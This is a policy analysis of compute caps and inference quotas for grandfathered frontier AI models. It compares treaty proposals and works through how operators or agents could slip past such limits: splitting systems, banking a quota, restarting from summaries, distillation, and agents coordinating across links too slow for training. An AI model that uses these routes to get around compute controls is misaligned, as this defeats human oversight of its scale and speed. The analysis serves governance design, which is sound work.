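# Limits on inference compute and deployment scale for frontier models kept above a training cap

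## Training caps and the models already above them

A training cap is a legal ceiling on the amount of computing that a developer may use to train one AI model. Several groups have proposed an international cap to stop or slow the arrival of AI systems that people could not control. The cap would forbid new training runs above the ceiling, but developers have already trained dozens of models above the lowest ceiling proposed, and many of those models are in daily use. If a treaty lets these "grandfathered" models stay in service, governments will have to decide whether to limit how much anyone runs them. Such a limit is called a deployment quota, whether it restricts the number of copies, the amount of computation, speed or use.

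### Training, inference and the units that measure them

Training sets a model's weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs while the weights stay fixed. Examples include a chat reply and a day's work by an agent, a model that carries out a long task in many steps with tools such as a code editor.

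Both activities use arithmetic operations, which are counted in FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Total FLOP is the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times each chip's peak speed, times the fraction of that peak they reach in practice. Speed is usually expressed in H100-equivalents, where one equals the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak perform 10^24 FLOP in about four days.

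Language models read and write in tokens, which are roughly short words or parts of words. Many large models use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, to process each token. Each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so as a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the figure that *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses to check its own training total. The extra 4 FLOP come from working back through the network to find how each weight should change. Both rules leave out the computation needed to compare each token with the ones before it, so they give underestimates for very long texts.

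By these two rules, training a model takes 6PD FLOP and running it takes 2PT FLOP, where P is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens and T is the number of tokens processed in service. The two are equal when T = 3D, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed 30 trillion. With 100 billion active parameters, processing each token in service takes 2×10^11 FLOP, and a single H100 could in theory process about 5,000 tokens a second. Real services process fewer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

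An instance is one running copy of a model working on one stream of tokens. A developer trains the weights once and can then run as many instances as the available chips allow. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware, has estimated that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That number is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

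Applying the inference rule to a model requires its number of active parameters. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that the leading laboratories have stopped reporting parameter counts. Outsiders can estimate training compute more easily, which is one reason caps are defined in terms of it.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed draft of a training cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty article by article, with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run inspections.

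The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the site, must then approve the run in writing. A version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article IV*, lets the developer go ahead with a run in this range if the inspecting agency has not replied within 30 days. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Operations in a lower-precision number format still count in full.

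A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which ordinarily means further training after a model's first large run. The draft extends the term to any training of a model that predates the treaty, so an old model gets a tenth of the allowance of a new one. The largest model in the *Thomson* report took about 4.6×10^23 FLOP. Under the draft, a single run of that size would need approval if it trained a new model from scratch, and would be illegal if it started from a model older than the treaty.

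Scher and colleagues would have preferred to cap what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they used training compute as a proxy. They set the cap slightly below the frontier of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. They left a margin because algorithms improve, citing an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. The cap is strict by the field's standards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set a numerical training cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and MIRI's is the lowest.

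### How the draft treats older models

A training cap set below the current frontier leaves some existing models above it. Earlier arms control treaties also set limits below existing levels. The precedents cited in the MIRI draft include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which led the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. In both cases the parties destroyed the surplus, whereas the MIRI draft leaves the models above its cap in service.

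Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had openly released the weights of many of them, so anyone may hold a copy, and no inspector can recall the copies. They judged that preventing large modifications to these models was feasible but preventing people from using them was not, which is why the proposal tightly limits post-training and does not limit use.

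That argument is sound for small-scale use but weaker for large-scale use. Under the same draft, any group of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a declared facility, where inspectors check what the chips are doing. Anyone may run a released model unobserved on a smaller group, and 16 H100s could in theory process about 80,000 tokens a second for the 100-billion-parameter model described above. Inspectors monitor the larger groups whether a model's weights are public or secret, so the inability to recall released weights does not explain why a monitored data centre should have no limit on running such models. Allowing this was the drafters' choice, since the commentary lists "running old models" among the things data centres may go on doing, and the articles on training and on consolidating chips do not cap the volume.

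The draft's definitions have the same effect, because they define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which excludes inference however much compute it uses. Ten thousand H100s would reach the training ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP by training one new model for four days, but they could use that much compute every four days for years to answer queries with an old model without the ban applying. The draft also bans the deployment of superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but that ban applies to a kind of system, regardless of how much it is used. Some other proposals cap inference.

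### How many models are above the line

How many models would be grandfathered depends on the cap's level and when it takes effect. In a list that ends in mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that level. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's cap.

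| If the cap were | Models above it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 (Scher and colleagues) | mid-2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and up to 22 more (Epoch AI) | mid-2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 30, range 10 to 80 (Epoch AI projection) | start of 2027 |
| 10^27 FLOP | none publicly known (Epoch AI) | 2026 |

The first two rows are more than a year out of date. Stanford HAI counted 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025 alone, at all scales, and a large share of what the leading developers release now takes more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Probably well over a hundred models are above MIRI's line in late 2026. That number will keep rising as long as no cap is in force. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

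These counts depend on what counts as a separate model and on rough estimates of training compute. Epoch AI treats models that share one large training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was post-trained from V3, count once. A regulator who counted every variant in service would get a much larger number. Epoch AI regards its best compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative to within a factor of 30, so a model that it puts at 2×10^24 FLOP could be above or below MIRI's cap. This uncertainty hardly matters for the MIRI draft, which treats all models older than the agreement alike. But a quota that applied only to models above the cap would need a register of them, and developers would have to open their training records to settle the doubtful cases.

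### The condition on leaving inference alone

Scher and colleagues attach a condition to their light treatment of old models when they explain why the world should not wait and pause later. If someone has already trained a system that could do catastrophic harm through inference, they write, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training." They say the same of a system that could substantially automate AI development, because it could offset limits on hardware by speeding up the search for more efficient algorithms. Their framework concentrates on training, and they accept that controls on inference would require "more invasive measures". So the draft leaves old models alone because they thought the models of 2025 were safe enough to run.

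In mid-2025 the leading models could be described as systems that solved hard exam questions and, by some companies' account, wrote a substantial share of those companies' code. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by the autumn of 2026 GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the institute's standard for an employee in a November 2026 trial on its real work.

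The Firefox result shows that a model whose weights anyone can download can do serious offensive work through inference alone. It does not show that the condition has been met, because an attack on a browser with more than 200 million users does not amount to the destruction of humanity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap between open-weight models and those with secret weights at about four months since January 2026. An agreement that entered into force in 2027 would grandfather the models of 2027, and the authors' judgement about the models of 2025 would not carry over to them.

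Whether a treaty should add a deployment quota to its training cap depends on whether unlimited use of the models already above the cap would defeat the cap's purpose, and whether anyone could check that a data centre was keeping to the quota.

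## What a limit on running a model could count

Governments would adopt a deployment quota because they feared what a model might do at scale, such as outpacing the people who oversee it. Inspectors cannot count danger, so the treaty would have to name a measurable proxy for it. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule stops serving its purpose, or works against it, because the drafters chose a proxy carelessly or technology changed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, found that most proposed agreements count only the computing used in training. It notes that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should also include the computing used in post-training and inference.

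A limit on inference could cap the compute used for one answer, the speed of one connected system, the number of instances running at once, the total compute used over a period, or the volume of use.

### Five quantities

A limit on computing per answer addresses inference scaling, which means using more computing on each task to get better answers from the same model. If inspectors judged a model safe after short tests, a much longer run might produce work they never saw it do. Under a limit of 10^18 FLOP per answer, a model with 100 billion active parameters could write five million tokens, which takes 28 hours at 50 tokens a second. An agent nearing the limit could summarize its progress, end the answer and start a new one from the summary. It could continue a task this way for a year while keeping every answer within the limit.

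Limiting the speed of one connected system, in FLOP/s, addresses the worry that AI will plan and act faster than people can follow or interrupt. An operator could get around the limit by splitting the system into two that exchange text, each with its own chips and name. FLOP/s is also an imprecise measure of speed, because it usually refers to a chip's peak. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that peak figures become a less reliable guide to how much computing AI systems have as hardware diversifies. Two chips with the same peak can differ widely in tokens per second if one fetches data from memory faster.

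The number of instances matters if the worry is many copies of a model acting together or searching thousands of programs for flaws at once. But instances are hard to count. A server processes many streams of tokens in one batch, starts a stream in a fraction of a second and drops it when the answer ends. The rule would have to specify whether an agent counts while it waits ten minutes for a software test to finish, since it uses almost no computing in that time. A quota on instances also needs a speed limit for each one, because an operator allowed 1,000 instances could otherwise run each at 500 tokens a second instead of 50 and have it switch between ten tasks, which gives the output of 10,000 ordinary instances.

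Total computing over a period measures how much AI labour an operator gets, whether from many slow copies or a few fast ones. It suits worries about cumulative work, such as work on AI research. Its weakness is that it doesn't restrict when the computing happens. A quota of 10^25 FLOP a month averages about 4×10^18 FLOP/s, but an operator who saved the whole quota for one day could run at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. The operator could also turn away ordinary customers and spend everything on the activity the treaty's drafters feared most.

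Volume of use, in tokens, requests or users, measures how far a model has spread. More users means more people who might misuse it and more who depend on it. But a single request can be a question about the weather or a week of programming, and a single user can be a company that resells access to ten thousand others. Tokens are a better unit, but the developer decides how to divide text into them, and a vocabulary of longer tokens gives a lower count for the same text. The rule would also have to specify whether to count the tokens a model reads and those it generates while reasoning.

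For one model running steadily on one kind of chip, the last four quantities rise and fall together. They diverge when the operator changes the model, the software or the schedule.

### Aguirre's accounting

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that calls for hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI, gives the most exact definitions. Anthony Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, but the essay gives a personal view. It counts computing by starting from a single output and working backwards.

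The compute causal graph of an output is the set of digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes the inference that produced the output, the training of the model and the preparation of the training data. If another AI model produced some of that data, that model's training and inference are included too. The tracing stops wherever a human "has provided a significant change to the input". Aguirre includes a computation unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

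Three quantities follow from the graph. Training Compute is the total FLOP in the graph of a neural network. Output Compute is the total FLOP in the graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed. Inference Compute Rate is how fast Output Compute grows over a series of outputs. If C₁ and C₂ are the Output Compute of two successive outputs, and t is the time between them, the rate is (C₂ − C₁)/t.

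In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes starting limits of 10^27 FLOP on the computing behind any output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computing. Developers would have to report on any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need another 9×10^26 FLOP of inference before one of its outputs reached the limit. At 10^20 operations a second, that would take about 104 days. A single instance of a 100-billion-parameter model, writing 50 tokens a second, would need almost three million years. A larger training run leaves less room for inference. Grok 4, trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP, could run for 58 days at 10^20 operations a second.

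These figures apply only to inference that the final output depends on. A chat with one customer normally has no effect on a chat with another, so a company could answer questions for decades without any output coming near 10^27 FLOP. The limit restricts long chains of automated work in which each step builds on earlier ones. Writing a summary and starting again does not reset the count, because the inference behind the summary still counts. In this respect, the definition is much better than a plain limit on compute per answer.

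Human involvement resets the count, but the definition does not specify how much is enough. An employee who rewrote the agents' plan every evening might bring the total back to little more than the Training Compute. Aguirre also excludes the computing spent on trial models that a developer trains and then discards on human judgement. If the same exemption applied to answers, a firm that generated 10,000 answers and had an employee choose the best would count only one. If a program made the choice instead, the firm would count all 10,000, because a change in any of them could have changed the choice.

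The essay is also inconsistent about what the larger limit covers. The chapter applies 10^27 FLOP to the computing behind any output, while two appendices apply it to training. A model whose training used 9.9×10^26 FLOP could do about 28 hours of dependent work at full speed under the chapter's version, but could run indefinitely under the appendices' version, subject only to the speed limit. Treaty drafters would have to choose between the two, and only the chapter's version limits how long a retained model may work on one problem.

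### How many instances a speed limit allows

A limit in FLOP/s can be converted to a number of instances. Let S be the permitted peak speed, u the fraction of that peak the chips reach, P the number of active parameters and r the tokens per second for each instance. Each token takes 2P FLOP, so the number of instances is uS/(2Pr).

If a model has 10^11 active parameters and each instance generates 50 tokens a second on chips that reach 20 per cent of their peak, each instance performs 10^13 operations a second and takes up 5×10^13 FLOP/s of peak capacity. One H100 could then run 20 instances. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is equivalent to the peak capacity of about 100,000 H100s, which would run about 2 million instances.

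Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion text tokens a month, or about 185 million a second, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*. Two million instances at 50 tokens a second produce 100 million tokens a second, so one system at Aguirre's limit could handle more than half of Google's text traffic. Google probably serves much of that traffic with smaller models, so the comparison is loose.

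The number of instances depends on every assumption. If the limit applied to operations actually performed, an operator could use 500,000 H100s at 20 per cent of their peak and run 10 million instances. An operator could also run ten times as many instances of a model with 10 billion active parameters as of one with 100 billion. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take 104 days if the chips performed 10^20 operations each second, but about 17 months if 10^20 were their peak and they reached a fifth of it.

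A treaty would also need to specify the number format, or parties could disagree several-fold about the speed of the same machine. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which implies that a B200 is about ten times as fast as an H100. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is only a little more than twice as fast. Comparing 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 with 16-bit arithmetic on the H100 gives roughly the ten-to-one ratio.

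Koopmanschap and Barten list a stricter speed limit, 10^19 FLOP/s, for *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. This limit may not apply to the same thing as Aguirre's. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s for the plan. The same figure appears in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the campaign group that published the plan, where it applies to data centres and cloud providers, whatever model they run. If the 10^19 limit is on the same scale, it limits a facility or a company.

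The effect of a 10^19 FLOP/s limit depends heavily on what it covers. Applied to one model, it would be ten times as strict as Aguirre's limit. Applied to one building, it would let a company run the same model in 50 buildings. Applied to a whole company, it would require Google to switch off more than 99 per cent of its late-2025 capacity.

The lowest threshold of this kind is the draft agreement's 16 H100-equivalents, which is high enough that most household use falls below it, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The table converts all five thresholds using the assumptions above.

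| Speed | Proposed use | H100s | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s | monitoring of a cluster (MIRI) | 16 | 320 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | licence for a data centre or cloud provider (ControlAI) | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | reporting on a model (Aguirre) | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | ceiling in Miotti's plan (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | ceiling on one system's output (Aguirre) | 100,000 | 2 million |

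### What counts as one system

Suppose a company runs the same model on 400,000 H100s at four sites, with 100,000 at each. If each site counts as a system, the company complies, because each is exactly at Aguirre's limit. If everything the company operates counts as one system, it is at four times the limit. If a system is a set of computations that affect one another, the answer depends on what the 8 million instances are doing. They are separate systems, each far below the limit, if each serves a separate customer, but a single system over the limit if they all work on one project and read each other's results.

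Aguirre's formal definition groups computations by their effects, but the working approximation in the same appendix groups them by hardware, taking the rate for a model doing steady inference to be roughly the total speed of the cluster. For a site that serves separate customers, the approximation gives 10^20 FLOP/s, while the definition gives about 10^13 FLOP/s for each conversation. Inspectors would find the approximation far easier to use because they could calculate it from the number and type of chips, whereas the definition would require them to know which instances read which outputs.

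Hardware boundaries suit training better than inference. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, so a slow connection between them is an effective barrier. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second between server racks, and suggests checking that the flow stays below, for example, 100 kilobytes a second. A token is about four bytes of text, so an instance that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes a second, and even the slow link could carry the full output of 500 instances. Agents that share only their conclusions need much less, so thousands could work as one team across a connection too slow for training.

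If 10,000 agents keep their notes in a shared file, a hardware rule would treat agents in different buildings as parts of different systems. Under Aguirre's definition, when an agent reads the file, the computing behind every note in it counts toward the agent's next output. The training of the shared model counts only once, because it is the same computation for all the agents. This makes sense for a team with a common goal, but the definition, taken literally, also joins otherwise unrelated agents if one reads a web page that another wrote. The exception for significant human changes keeps the count from including much of the world's AI use, so the scheme depends on how regulators define "significant human changes."

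When a large model calls a small one, Aguirre's accounting adds their training compute together. A model trained with 9×10^26 FLOP would exceed the limit the first time it called one trained with 2×10^26, even for a minor task such as translating a menu. A simpler quota, which counts only the large model's tokens, can miss most of the work. If a large retained model wrote a 1,000-token plan and small models, which have no quota, used 100,000 tokens to carry it out, the quota would count about 1 per cent of the tokens, although the large model directed all the work.

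A compressed copy of a model gives nearly the same answers but takes less compute to run. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Aguirre counts the training of both, so a small model distilled from one at 5×10^26 FLOP counts as more than 5×10^26, however little compute its own training took. This closes a loophole in the limit on output, but it doesn't stop a developer from running more instances. If the copy has a tenth of the active parameters, the same speed limit allows ten times as many. A quota that listed models by name would miss the copy unless it also covered models derived from them.

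Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model for a particular purpose, adds very little to a model's total training compute. Aguirre counts the original training, the fine-tuning and the data preparation, so 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning raises the total for a 10^26 FLOP model by 0.01 per cent. Fine-tuned variants are harder to handle under quotas on instances or tokens. If each variant had its own quota, a company could multiply its allowance by releasing ten variants. If all variants shared one quota, thousands of unconnected firms that had fine-tuned the same open-weight model would share it too, and somebody would have to divide it among them. ControlAI's proposed application licence avoids this counting by covering modified versions of a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that bring no significant gain in ability.

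A speed limit per system is clear only when "system" means a site or a company, because a regulator can find their boundaries. Neither definition addresses the worry about coordinated agents very well. The causal definition addresses it much better but would be very hard to apply to agents that read freely from the internet.

### How quotas age

Aguirre suggests that chips could operate under metered licences, issued for a set amount of time, FLOP or possibly tokens. As technology improves, a fixed quota allows more work, and how much more depends on the unit. A tenfold efficiency gain can mean that each token takes a tenth of the FLOP, usually because a smaller model does the same job, or that each task takes a tenth of the tokens, because the model reasons more briefly. Better software can also keep chips busier, though chips that already reach 20 per cent of their peak can gain at most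 fivefold from this. The table shows how many times as many tasks an unchanged quota would allow after each kind of improvement.

| Unit of the quota | Each token takes a tenth of the FLOP | Each task takes a tenth of the tokens | Chips reach 40% of peak, up from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP performed | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Tokens | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Chip-hours | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Instances at a fixed speed | 1 | 10 | 1 |

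Tokens and instances are the best units in this comparison, and chip-hours are the worst. A limit on chip-hours also loosens as chips improve. Performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers rose 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that rate, a fixed number of chip-hours would allow about ten times as many operations after five years.

A limit in FLOP/s stays the same as chips get faster, but smaller and smaller installations can reach it. Today it takes ten thousand H100s to reach 10^19 FLOP/s. If chips kept improving 1.6-fold a year for the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* is meant to cover, a single chip would reach that speed. Aguirre acknowledges the problem, and adds that better algorithms could require lower limits or make the amount of computing largely irrelevant.

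The price of AI gives some indication of how fast efficiency is improving. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tracked the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of tests, on the cheapest model that reached a given score. That cost is the price per token times the number of tokens used, so it reflects both cheaper tokens and shorter reasoning. It fell by a median of 73-fold a year across score levels, or tenfold about every six and a half months.

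That figure is very uncertain. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the trends with smaller statistical errors, the average became 32,000-fold a year, mainly because of one score level. The trend for that level begins with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was expensive and used many tokens. Without that level, the weighted average was 27-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold.

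None of these numbers measures how fast a quota on a retained model would loosen. Prices include profit margins and respond to competition. More importantly, the cheapest model that reaches a given score is often a new one, while a grandfathered model keeps the same number of parameters unless someone compresses it. Its operator would still benefit from better chips and serving software, but those account for only part of the fall in prices. The 73-fold figure is more relevant to a quota on all AI use. It also suggests another way that a quota on old models alone could become obsolete. If developers can still train new models below the cap, some of these may come to do the same work without using any of the quota.

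How quickly an inference quota becomes outdated depends partly on the rest of the treaty. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that training compute tracks ability best when algorithmic progress is restricted, which the draft treaty's research controls would do. Those controls would also keep an inference quota from becoming outdated as quickly, though engineers could still make existing chips run models more efficiently by improving ordinary serving software.

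Regulators could also lower the quota at regular intervals. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review training thresholds at least once a year and as often as every couple of months. If the efficiency of all AI use improved 73-fold a year, the amount of work permitted by a quota in FLOP would double between reviews held every two months. Aguirre cites a much slower trend from image recognition, where the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, regulators would have to cut the quota by 60 per cent at each annual review to keep the permitted amount of work constant.

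## Whether more computing at run time can replace more training

A training cap limits AI capabilities only if training compute does. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published a chart showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics test rose with the computing it used on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord that the research group Forethought published in February 2025, examines what this could mean for regulation. A developer might make up for missing training by using more computing at run time, where a training cap does not apply.

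### The argument for a leak

The argument has three premises. First, the same weights perform better when an operator uses more computing on each task. Second, the cap counts only the computing used for training. Third, an affordable amount of extra inference can improve performance as much as a large amount of extra training. If all three hold, a model below the cap, or an old model frozen by the treaty, can reach a level of ability that the drafters wanted to prevent.

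In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Ord suggests a rule of thumb that counts each order of magnitude of extra inference as 0.7 of an order of magnitude of training. Four orders of magnitude of inference then count as 2.8 of training, so the model performs like one trained with about 6×10^26 FLOP. The 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1 in earlier studies, and across that range the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. An operator could multiply inference by 100,000 for a few important problems without increasing it for ordinary queries.

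Ord (2025) revised his February essay in October as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, keeping the example but drawing a milder conclusion. In February, Ord warned that inference scaling threatened to break regulation by training thresholds. In October, he wrote that it complicates such regulation, but that governments need not abandon the thresholds, because models with more training also gain from inference and will probably remain the most capable.

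That is reassuring for a law like the EU AI Act, which uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute to select models for closer scrutiny, because such a law works as long as training compute still roughly ranks models by ability. A training cap is meant to stop any new system from passing a certain level of ability, which is harder. A small model that passes that level defeats the cap's purpose, even if a larger model would do better still.

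Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, calls the problem "threshold decoupling" and gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. R1 took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train, well under the EU's threshold, and matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. This is weak evidence for the exchange rate, because the comparison doesn't show that o1 took more training compute than R1, and R1's developers had also improved their algorithms and post-training. Better evidence comes from running the same weights at different inference budgets, or from comparing models of known training compute at the same inference budget.

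### How extra computing improves an answer

The most familiar method is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. This lets it break a problem into parts, find mistakes and try another approach. The model needs some training to do this well. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on three tests of science and mathematics, a model without that training would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. The extra training can take very little compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). MIRI's draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training on an old model, which is probably enough to teach it to reason.

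An operator can also run a model many times on the same problem and keep the best result. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 per cent, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct answer and 500 give more than 99 per cent, but when p is zero, more attempts do not help.

The operator still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass a set of tests, but hard for an essay or a medical opinion. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help if the right one appears once in a hundred attempts.

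METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, collected evidence on whether run-time computing can replace training in a note on measures of ability. AlphaCode, a system that enters programming contests, solved almost no problems with one try, over 15 per cent with 1,000 tries and over 30 per cent with a million. The second thousandfold increase only doubled the score. In a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. But where no automatic checker existed, the usual methods of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

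In a search, the model also evaluates partial solutions, and a program uses those evaluations to choose which to extend. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, according to Ord's October report. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, so search took the system from professional level to far beyond any human. Go suits search unusually well because a computer can simulate its moves exactly and determine who has won. Agents working in parallel can combine these methods, each trying a different approach or taking a different part of the problem.

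Ord expects the largest gains on tasks that have checkable answers, involve many steps, or take people a long time. Several abilities that worry the drafters fit this description. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and anyone can time a training algorithm to see whether it has become faster.

### Estimates of the exchange rate

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made an early estimate of this tradeoff for Epoch AI in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They studied five techniques, including repeated attempts, tree search and pruning, which removes less useful weights from a model. They concluded that using 10 to 100 times more compute for inference could reduce training compute by about a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that techniques and tasks vary too much for precise numbers.

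Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that for most tasks, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 100 times more training compute, after which ability usually levels off. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Ord's example needs inference to replace 1,000 times more training compute. By these figures, that is possible in mathematics and coding, with perhaps ten times the inference compute Ord assumed, but not in most other tasks.

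These estimates are less independent than they look. Villalobos worked on both studies, and Ord's range relies partly on the 2023 one.

Ruiloba Portilla used newer data, grouping public benchmark results by the models' estimated training compute and by how many tokens they produced, then averaging the ten best scores in each group. To score 70 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, models in one training band needed 111,300 output tokens in total, while models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla states that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the token counts give a ratio of 14 (about 1.2 orders of magnitude). On a test of reasoning over long documents, the ratio was about ten.

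Either figure is large enough to matter for MIRI's cap. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with only three times as much compute as the cap allows, and at these rates a model at the cap could make up the difference by using roughly four to five times as many tokens.

Comparing tokens also overstates how much extra computing the exchange requires. A model with less training is usually smaller, so it uses less computing per token. If developers increase parameters and training data in proportion, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Cutting training compute tenfold then makes the model, and the computing per token, about 3.2 times smaller. Using 14 times as many tokens therefore takes only about 4.5 times as many FLOP. With the stated ratio of 25, it takes about eight times as many.

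Some pairs of models differ greatly from this pattern. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. But the larger model has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller has 3.6 billion, so the larger one uses only 1.4 times as much compute per token. Comparing these two models by tokens therefore gives nearly the same result as comparing them by FLOP.

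The two models are also on opposite sides of MIRI's cap, at about 5×10^24 and 5×10^23 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at different levels of reasoning effort and found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. Both usually improved with more tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools while talking to a customer, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tests. These rates come from only two effort settings per model, but if the pattern is general, small models can raise their scores on moderate tasks by using more tokens and will struggle to do so on the hardest ones.

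For each estimate, the table shows how much more inference a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need to perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, assuming the rate holds over that whole range.

| Estimate | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Forethought essay, using the 0.7 rule | about 700 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times |
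| Ruiloba Portilla, in tokens | 200 to 630 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, converted to FLOP as above | 20 to 63 times |

### Agents with large budgets

Most of these estimates come from question-and-answer tests or from older systems. Agents can use much more computing, because they can run programs, see what went wrong and try again.

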